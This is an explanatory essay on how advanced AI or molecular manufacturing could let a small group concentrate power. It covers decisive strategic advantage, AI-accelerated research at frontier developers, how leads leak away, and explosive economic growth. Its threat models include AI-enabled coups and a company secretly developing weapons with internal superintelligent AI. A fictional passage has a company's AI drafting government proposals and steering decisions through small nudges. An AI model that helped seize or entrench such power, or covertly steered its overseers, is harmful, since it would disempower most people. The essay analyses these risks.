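# Concentration of power through advanced AI or nanotechnology, and the bottlenecks that could limit it

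## What would it mean for AI or nanotechnology to concentrate power?

Advanced technology would concentrate power if it let a small group of people gain economic, military and political strength that nobody else could match or take away, because the group controlled machines that do the work of everyone else. The literature deals mainly with artificial intelligence capable of most human work and with a proposed kind of nanotechnology in which factories would build products molecule by molecule. The group might be the leadership of a company, the government of a country, or a few individuals inside either. This differs from the danger of AI seizing power for itself against its makers' wishes, because here people hold the power and control the machines.

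### The technologies and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts in virtually every field. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its day. Many accounts of how one developer could pull ahead depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress accelerates rapidly. Each system would speed up work on its successor, so the first developer to reach that point might widen its lead before any other reached it.

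Molecular manufacturing, also known as atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making objects with machines that place atoms or molecules in exact positions. The Foresight Institute, an organization that promotes nanotechnology, compares it to an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and a million times faster. A nanofactory, which nobody has built, would make things this way at a useful scale and could build copies of itself, so the owner of one might soon own a great many.

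Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) coined the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to permit complete world domination. The holder of such a lead could then form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the top. Participants in an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), applied the idea to the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One of them, Joshua Fox, thought the United States might have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replenished its stock. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a very large part of its territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace argued that even if the United States could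 have taken over the world that way, a small group inside the country could hardly have done so, because the group would have needed the cooperation of the aircrews, the bomb factories and the rest of the government.

A bottleneck is an input or step whose limited supply or speed caps the whole process, however plentiful everything else is. For example, a developer whose AI systems are brilliant engineers can run only as many copies of them as its chips allow. A bottleneck is a chokepoint when one or a few firms or states control it and can deny it to others. Bottlenecks can therefore slow a leader down, and they can also give leverage to whoever controls them. A lead also shrinks through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first owner to others by sale, imitation, leaks or independent invention.

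### Three kinds of power, and how one becomes another

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Economic power works through income and productive assets, military power through force or the threat of it, and political power through the authority to make rules and decisions that others follow. They also include epistemic power, which is control over what people know and believe, and which can help its holder gain or keep any of the others.

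Economic, military and political power can each be used to gain the others. Money buys weapons and pays for soldiers, lobbyists and election campaigns, and a government that draws most of its revenue from a few companies has a strong reason to please them. An army can seize a ministry or an oilfield. Governments command armies, set their budgets and decide who may own what. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company or country at the technological frontier might use such conversions to make a temporary lead permanent, by filing sweeping patents on an unprecedented scale or by using its influence while it lasted to shape national and international regulation in its own favour.

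Wealth can fail to convert into military power, however, and those who already have military power may seize the wealth. A rich company usually has no army. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano judged it significantly more likely that an economically dominant firm would have its assets confiscated by force than that a productive firm would start stealing the world's resources and get away with it. An owner of very productive machines who cannot defend them, or who depends on a state to defend them, falls short of dominance.

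### How concentrated power is now

Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. International Monetary Fund projections for 2026, charted in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, put the United States slightly above a quarter, at over $31.8 trillion out of $123.6 trillion, or about 26%. The five largest economies together account for more than 55%. Which country leads depends on how output is measured. Using the same IMF data, StatisticsTimes (2026) finds the United States $11.2 trillion ahead of China at market exchange rates, but China $11.7 trillion ahead after adjusting for price differences.

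Amazon ended Walmart's 12-year run as the largest company by revenue, with just over $700 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Cebr's *World Economic League Table* estimates world output that year at $117 trillion, so Amazon's revenue equals about 0.6% of it, the same proportion that Hadshar calculated for Walmart. This overstates Amazon's share of the world economy, since revenue includes what a firm pays its suppliers and world output counts only the value that each firm adds. Still, there is some consolidation among the largest companies. *The Fortune Global 500 gets top-heavy—and more powerful than ever* (Brady, 2026) reports that the 50 largest companies take a third of the revenue of the largest 500 and 39% of their profits. It also equates the 500 companies' revenue of $43.1 trillion with two-thirds of world output, but the correct figure is about 37%, in line with the "more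 than one-third" on Fortune's own page for the list.

Wages spread income more widely than ownership does. Hadshar estimates that around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. Wealth and votes are distributed far less evenly. The three richest men hold around $1 trillion while over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

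The supply of AI is highly concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. None of these companies is close to ruling anything. But if AI came to do most of the world's work, the relevant shares would be closer to these than to Amazon's 0.6%.

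### What would count as extreme

AI could worsen the old problems of monopoly and dictatorship without creating a new kind of problem. Hadshar sets a much higher threshold, a world in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. No institution does that today, not even the most powerful government, so a group that seized one government would still be far from that threshold.

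Stead and Hobbs set three conditions. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power; the group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people; and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A chip monopoly might meet only the first condition. A dictator who used AI surveillance to make one regime permanent would do terrible harm but would not disempower most of the world's people. Hadshar's criterion concerns the scope of the decisions, and Stead and Hobbs add how long the arrangement lasts. Together they give a workable threshold, which is met when a handful of people decide the most important questions for most of humanity and nobody else can vote them out, outcompete them or overthrow them.

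A country could cross that threshold while its parliament still meets. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar imagines elections continuing as before, won by whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. The written profile includes a longer fictional version, in which a company automates AI research in 2029 and the US government responds by putting all American AI development under one council, where the company secures three of nine seats. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. By 2035, the company's own AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, and its executives, together with those of one other AI company, get their way through thousands of small nudges. Hadshar calls the story very stylized. It is useful mainly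 because every step converts one kind of power into another without a coup.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Hadshar allows that the people in charge might turn out to be benevolent and that everyone else, though still without a say, might live in great material comfort.

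### Why power has depended on other people

A ruler or an owner can do very little alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) traces much of what is tolerable about modern states to this fact. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance did much to make them more inclusive and responsive. A state has a reason to pay for schools if it needs educated workers, and to extend political rights if it needs a motivated mass army. Kulveit and colleagues think the pressure from this dependence may matter even more than elections.

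Rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Workers can strike, officials can stall, and soldiers can decline to fire. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, makes the same point in its January 2026 document on how Claude should behave. It says that people trying to grab power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and that when enough of them refuse, the attempt becomes difficult or impossible. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have also had to keep the loyalty of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that company leaders have had to keep the support of their boards and senior executives.

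Large projects need the cooperation of many people, which limits the power of whoever leads them. Machines that replace those people remove that limit. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, as Hadshar points out. Their leaders had to recruit these workers and keep them willing. An owner of enough capable AI systems and robots could attempt something as large without persuading anybody that it was a good idea. A government whose revenue came from AI companies would lose a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If its police and soldiers were also automated, it would have less to fear from those citizens' anger.

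The closest thing to a test of this argument is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or other outside income and hardly taxes its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments that need their citizens less become more independent of them. In their account, people who are not taxed engage less in politics, and the state can buy the loyalty of social elites and the army. This evidence supports the argument only in part, because an oil state's army still consists of people whose loyalty it has to keep.

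History also shows that the need for people's cooperation often fails to check power. The Khmer Rouge relied on people to murder a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and the regime fell to a Vietnamese invasion, not to refusal from within. Seizing power doesn't always take many active supporters, either. Hadshar mentions the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Small forces like that succeed when the rest of the army stands aside out of fear, confusion or inertia. The need for cooperation has therefore never guaranteed decent government, but it has meant that any regime could fall if enough people stopped cooperating.

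Hadshar claims that AI could remove this possibility. If machines did all the economic and military work, people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert, so strikes and uprisings would be ineffective. If some necessary tasks still required people, those tasks would become the bottleneck, and Hadshar notes that human labour could then rise in value, though perhaps only for a while. The argument is therefore strongest for nearly complete automation and weakens with every essential job that still requires people.

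### How the idea developed

K. Eric Drexler made a version of the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought molecular manufacturing to a wide public. Drexler reasoned that most people matter to a state as workers, and that a state with self-copying molecular machines and advanced AI would not need their labor or expertise and could do without them altogether. Drexler hoped that a trustworthy "leading force" would develop the technology first.

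Bostrom's 2014 book shifted the discussion to AI and how quickly it could advance. Bostrom worried mainly about what a superintelligence would do with a decisive strategic advantage of its own, but any people who kept control of the superintelligence could use the same advantage.

Much of the work from 2025 onwards does not assume a sudden leap. Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, with no single moment of takeover. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the economic argument that governments lose their incentive to serve people whose work they no longer need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar studied deliberate seizures of power through AI-enabled coups. When Hadshar surveyed the field for 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people were working in it.

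By January 2026, Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, had included this argument in the rules it writes for its Claude models. It tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically required, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks.

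## Could the leading AI developer pull away from its rivals?

At the pace of progress in late 2026, a developer three months ahead of its rivals has models that can handle tasks nearly twice as long as the rivals' models can. If AI did most AI research and progress sped up greatly, a three-month lead could matter far more, perhaps enough to give the developer a decisive strategic advantage. So far, the leading developers' released models have stayed close in capability. The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic, and the public can see only part of it.

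### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

AI research needs people to think of improvements and write the code, and computing power to test which improvements work. A model that can do much of the researchers' work lets its owner try more ideas and choose experiments better. The next model then arrives sooner, or is better, and can take on more of the research. A rival three months behind goes through the same steps three months later. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that the gap in capability can still become much larger, because the leader's progress speeds up and three months' lead then represents more progress.

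Suppose capability, by some measure, doubles every *d* months and the rival is *g* months behind. The leader has had *g*/*d* more doublings, so its capability is 2^(*g*/*d*) times the rival's.

| Time for capability to double | One month ahead | Three months ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
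| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Half a month | 4 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The formula assumes a constant doubling time throughout the lead, so it exaggerates the gap while progress is still speeding up. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about 16 months, and the tenth takes only two weeks. At that point the leader is about 18 times as capable as a rival on the same path three months behind. That is much less than the formula's 64 times, but it is ten times the ratio at the start, even though the lead is still three months.

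The lead in time can change as well. A leader whose AI does more of the research may move faster than its rivals. If it doubled its pace for a year while a rival's pace stayed the same, its lead would grow by twelve months of progress at the old pace. The lead shrinks again if an obstacle, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that can't be sped up, slows the leader before it slows the rival. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* therefore compares the length of the lead with the time AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. If that took six weeks, a developer three months ahead would finish before its rival had started. If it took ten years, several developers would go through it together.

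"Capability" in the formula means whatever the chosen measure counts. It might be the length of the tasks a model can complete, its score on an index of tests, or the computing power that would once have been needed to train an equally good model. None of these measures a developer's power, and a doubling on one need not be a doubling on another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures capability in equal units, the way degrees Celsius measure temperature, so nobody can say how many times better one model is than another.

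Task length at least gives the ratios a concrete meaning. If the leader's model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, a ratio of 1.8 means the rival's model can complete 15-hour tasks. The rival can do much of the same work by dividing it into smaller pieces. At a ratio of 64, if the rival's model could complete 27-hour tasks, the leader's could complete tasks that take a skilled person about ten months of full-time work. Even that lead would bring dominance only if such long projects produced something decisive, such as a new weapon, that the rival could not get by other means.

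### How fast AI is improving

The evaluation nonprofit METR provides the best-known measure of task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. By January 2026 the set contained 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Newer models could complete much of the set, which made it hard to distinguish between them.

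In November, METR reported results on a harder set of much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025.

The doubling time matters more for the lead-time calculation than the horizons themselves, and it is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited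 stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results matter for the feedback loop because research also requires choosing what to work on, and it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. AI that writes code very well but picks poor research directions would speed up the loop, but people would still have to choose the directions.

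### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the feedback loop. It had evaluators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

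The published estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic was pulling away from other developers, but METR offered two other explanations: the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

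METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Human researchers still mattered a great deal. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

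*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for a runaway lead, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

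Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026 the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

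### Would the acceleration compound?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. To estimate how much, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each had supplied half of past growth and compute grew no faster than before, growth from algorithms would have to triple to double the total. Cotra's own assumptions give a speedup of about 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

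Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power for experiments, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now do ten days' work in a day. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12, although people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

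On the same assumptions, a shortage of computing power can weaken the loop so much that making the researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in the models speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Cotra thinks it could compound extremely rapidly, and says that on a naive extrapolation superintelligence would arrive within a year. Mowshowitz reads the evidence similarly but allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear or the companies could stop.

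Others expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. That would give rivals well over a decade to catch up by copying, hiring and building. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, only about two years after the debate.

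### How close the rivals are now

According to Cotra's comparison in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. Cotra also called ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. If an early advantage in automated research had already started to compound, the gap between the leader's released models and its rivals' should have been widening, but it was not.

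Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how long they took to match the closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a 93-day lag makes the leader about 1.8 times as capable as Kimi.

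Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar gap. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted METR's data and estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months. Mozilla calculated that closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The lead-time formula gives the same ratio for a 4.4-month lag if the doubling time is 5.5 months, which was Mozilla's estimate for closed models. With METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.3.

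Mozilla also estimated that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in less than a year. That projection is fragile because Mozilla also reports that the gap reopens with every release cycle. On September 1, the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

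How far ahead the leader appears to be depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring several years of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era and old ones become too easy, which hides the leader's advantage. They also judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Measured by those tasks, much commercially valuable capability reached the public within months.

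### How a lead leaks away

Rivals can start to imitate a success before they know how the leader achieved it. A new model shows them that a result is possible and roughly what kind of work leads to it, so they can abandon less promising lines of research. They can learn more from published papers and from using the product.

Distillation is a more direct kind of copying. A developer sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers contain much of what the rival paid to discover, and the developer gets them for the price of using the rival's model. The developer still needs computing power and a capable model to start from, and the copied answers may not teach its model everything the rival's model can do. Distillation also works only on models that the developer can use.

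A researcher who changes jobs can save the new employer months, even without taking any documents, by knowing which of a hundred experiments worked. States and companies can also steal model weights or methods. The Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly after four years, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is evidence that such knowledge is valuable to them.

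Open-weight releases spread capability furthest, since anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, study it and train it further. The developer cannot withdraw the model once it is released, so a country or company that lost access to the leading closed models would still have an open one only a few months behind.

The cost of any given level of performance is falling quickly as well. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study by Epoch AI of the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest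 just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition brings the price down.

These figures cover the price of running models, which is only part of what a rival would have to spend to build one. Roodman and Bye also acknowledge that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to useful work. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected in a comment on the article that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the price decline.

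Cheaper AI helps followers only if an older level of capability is enough for their purposes. Last year's best model, at a thirteenth of the price, may be good enough for a hospital or a small manufacturer, but it may not be for an army or a bank that has to defend its computers against the newest model. The leader benefits from falling costs too. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are therefore less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, since the newest models are both better and cheaper to run at any given level of capability. Falling costs that everybody shares spread AI widely but can leave the order of the developers unchanged.

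### What a leader could keep to itself

A developer could protect its lead by using its best model only inside the company. Rivals could then not distil the model or learn from using it, and might not know it existed. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with exclusive access to a vast workforce of superintelligent AI could quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Part of the leading developer's advantage already lies in models it has not released. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a sudden jump with one model, Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The steady acceleration appears only when METR adds models that Anthropic had not released. Comparisons of public models therefore understate the leader's advantage whenever it waits longer than its rivals to release. If a developer finished a model two months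 before releasing it, an open-weight model that matched it 93 days after release would be about five months behind.

Automated research would also leave fewer people who could leak a developer's secrets. Many employees now know part of how a leading model works, and any of them can resign, join a competitor or talk to a journalist. If AI systems, which cannot leave for a competitor, did nearly all of the research, only a handful of people might understand the whole project, and the rest of the company might not know how far it had progressed.

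However, a company that keeps its best model secret gives up sales that would help pay for its computing power, while a rival that sells a slightly worse model earns money and attracts customers. The company could still sell its second-best model, so it would lose less if it were far ahead than if its lead were narrow. It would lose least once automated research was worth more to it than selling access, which is also when a runaway lead would be most dangerous.

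Automating research would also make theft more rewarding. A spy who copies a human laboratory's files does not get the scientists needed to interpret the results and continue the work. In an automated laboratory, AI models do that work, so anyone who stole their weights and had enough chips to run them could catch up at once. Fewer people could betray such a company, but a single successful theft could eliminate most of its lead.

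## Could a lead in AI become economic dominance?

A lead in AI becomes economic power when its owner can use it to produce more than others and keep the proceeds. That power would become dominance if the owner's share of world output grew so large that everyone else's hardly mattered. A country that starts with a quarter of world output, as the United States does, could plausibly reach such a share, but it would have to stop others from copying its technology. A company would find this much harder, because it owns very little of the world's physical equipment and its rivals push down the price of what it sells.

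### The arithmetic of outgrowing the world

Economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same shares of world output. If American output is eight times British output and both double every 30 years, the ratio is still eight after a century. To produce more than the rest of the world combined, a country that starts with a smaller share has to grow faster than the rest for years. Suppose a country with 25% of world output grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's starts at one to three and rises by about 26% a year. The country passes half of world output in just under five years, 90% in about 14 and 99% in about 25.

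Rivals would have strong reasons to copy whatever let one country grow ten times as fast, so such a gap is unlikely to last 25 years. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson makes an argument, which he calls speculative, that does not depend on such a gap. In his argument, every country follows the same growth path, but growth keeps speeding up. This happens because once AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy can spend its output on making more workers, which it cannot do today. More output pays for more robots, which produce more output.

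Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, explains how new ideas strengthen the loop. Twice as many machines and workers can produce twice as much by running copies of existing factories. They can also do twice as much research, and any number of people can use a new idea without using it up, so output more than doubles. Growth is then superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises over time.

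In Davidson's simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Its output is then proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. A follower one year behind has output proportional to 1/(*T* − *t* + 1), so the leader's economy is 1 + 1/(*T* − *t*) times as large.

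| Years before *T* | Time until the leader's output next doubles | Leader's output relative to the follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 6 months | 2 times | 67% |
| 0.1 | 18 days | 11 times | 92% |
| 0.01 | 2 days | 101 times | 99% |

The follower stays exactly one year behind throughout, so the leader becomes overwhelmingly larger only when its economy doubles in days or weeks. Slower growth would be enough if the lead were longer. Real growth must stop accelerating before *T*, because factories take time to build and resources are finite. Davidson finds it plausible that the most advanced technology would allow the economy to double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

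### Trade and copying

In this model, countries that trade with each other grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. If the United States kept 25% of world output and stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

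However, no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, American firms would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. That would be catastrophic today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. A country with more than half of world output might be able to get terms that preserved its lead just by threatening to stop trading.

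Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy discoveries the leader has to make for itself, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI models leak through distillation, theft and employees changing jobs. Physical products are even harder to protect, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because AI that can do mental work but has few machines for physical work is most valuable to people who already have factories. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by telling a German manufacturer's workers how to build better robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose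 the revenue and Chinese competitors might win the customers.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to accept lower output in the short run and overrule its own exporters. In the scenario Davidson considers most likely, a bloc of the United States and its allies extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the American government might also try, and would be less reluctant to impoverish other democracies.

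Members of such a bloc might also hesitate for fear that some of their partners would later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might reassure them. A single country would not face this problem, because its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away.

Space could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A leader confined to Earth would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and other countries would catch up. They could not catch up if the leader had already claimed most of the solar system's energy. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the resources in space, which would preserve its share without raising it. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could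 take nearly all of them.

### Robots that build robots

How fast this could happen depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes the rapid growth that would follow once AI and robots can do the work of expanding industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, Davidson divides the industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots and automated factories build more of themselves, and finally molecular manufacturing takes over.

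The first stage needs few robots, since AI could give ordinary workers expert instructions. David Manheim objected that, in its estimate for this stage, *The industrial explosion* assumes that workers' abilities follow a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than the average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output by more than Davidson and Hadshar estimated.

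*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for the second stage. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used official US tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. In the model, robots and chips replace human workers, and the economy has to produce them. Binder calculated that if this economy reinvested everything, its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

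The result assumes no new technology. Today's economy grows slowly because a new factory is useless without people to staff it, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If they could build robots to do the work, they would have a reason to reinvest far more. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, and even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth.

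Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes in production methods, which lowers the central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months. A reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suggested that the supply of advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling every year, but doubted that it would prevent a fairly fast explosion. These doubling times apply to an economy already equipped for growth. Starting from today's factories, Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four.

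*Toward deep automation* warns against picturing this as humanoid robots taking over human jobs in existing factories, since machines can make machines in many other ways. This barely affects Binder's estimate, which requires cheap automated labour but not any particular form of it.

Even if output doubles every year, growth is still exponential, which limits the advantage of a head start. Binder points out that a two-year lead means four times the production. If the follower then grows at the same rate, the ratio stays at four. To go from 25% to 99% of world output, a country would need more than eight doublings while the rest of the world stood still, so it would have to keep the technology to itself for over eight years. An industrial explosion therefore brings dominance only if the leader can exclude others for a long time or if the growth rate keeps rising, as it does in Davidson's model.

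Differences in policy could matter as much as a head start. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, growing eightfold in five years. One that reinvested everything and doubled every year would grow 32-fold in the same period. A government that can suppress consumption and override local objections to new factories might therefore build the larger industrial economy even if another country reached AGI first. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this possible advantage for authoritarian states on the Forethought podcast.

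### When does an early lead last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models a leading bloc and a following bloc to find out when an early lead in AGI keeps growing. The model tracks the gaps in how good their AI is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI encourages wider deployment, deployment produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader and tends to close each gap.

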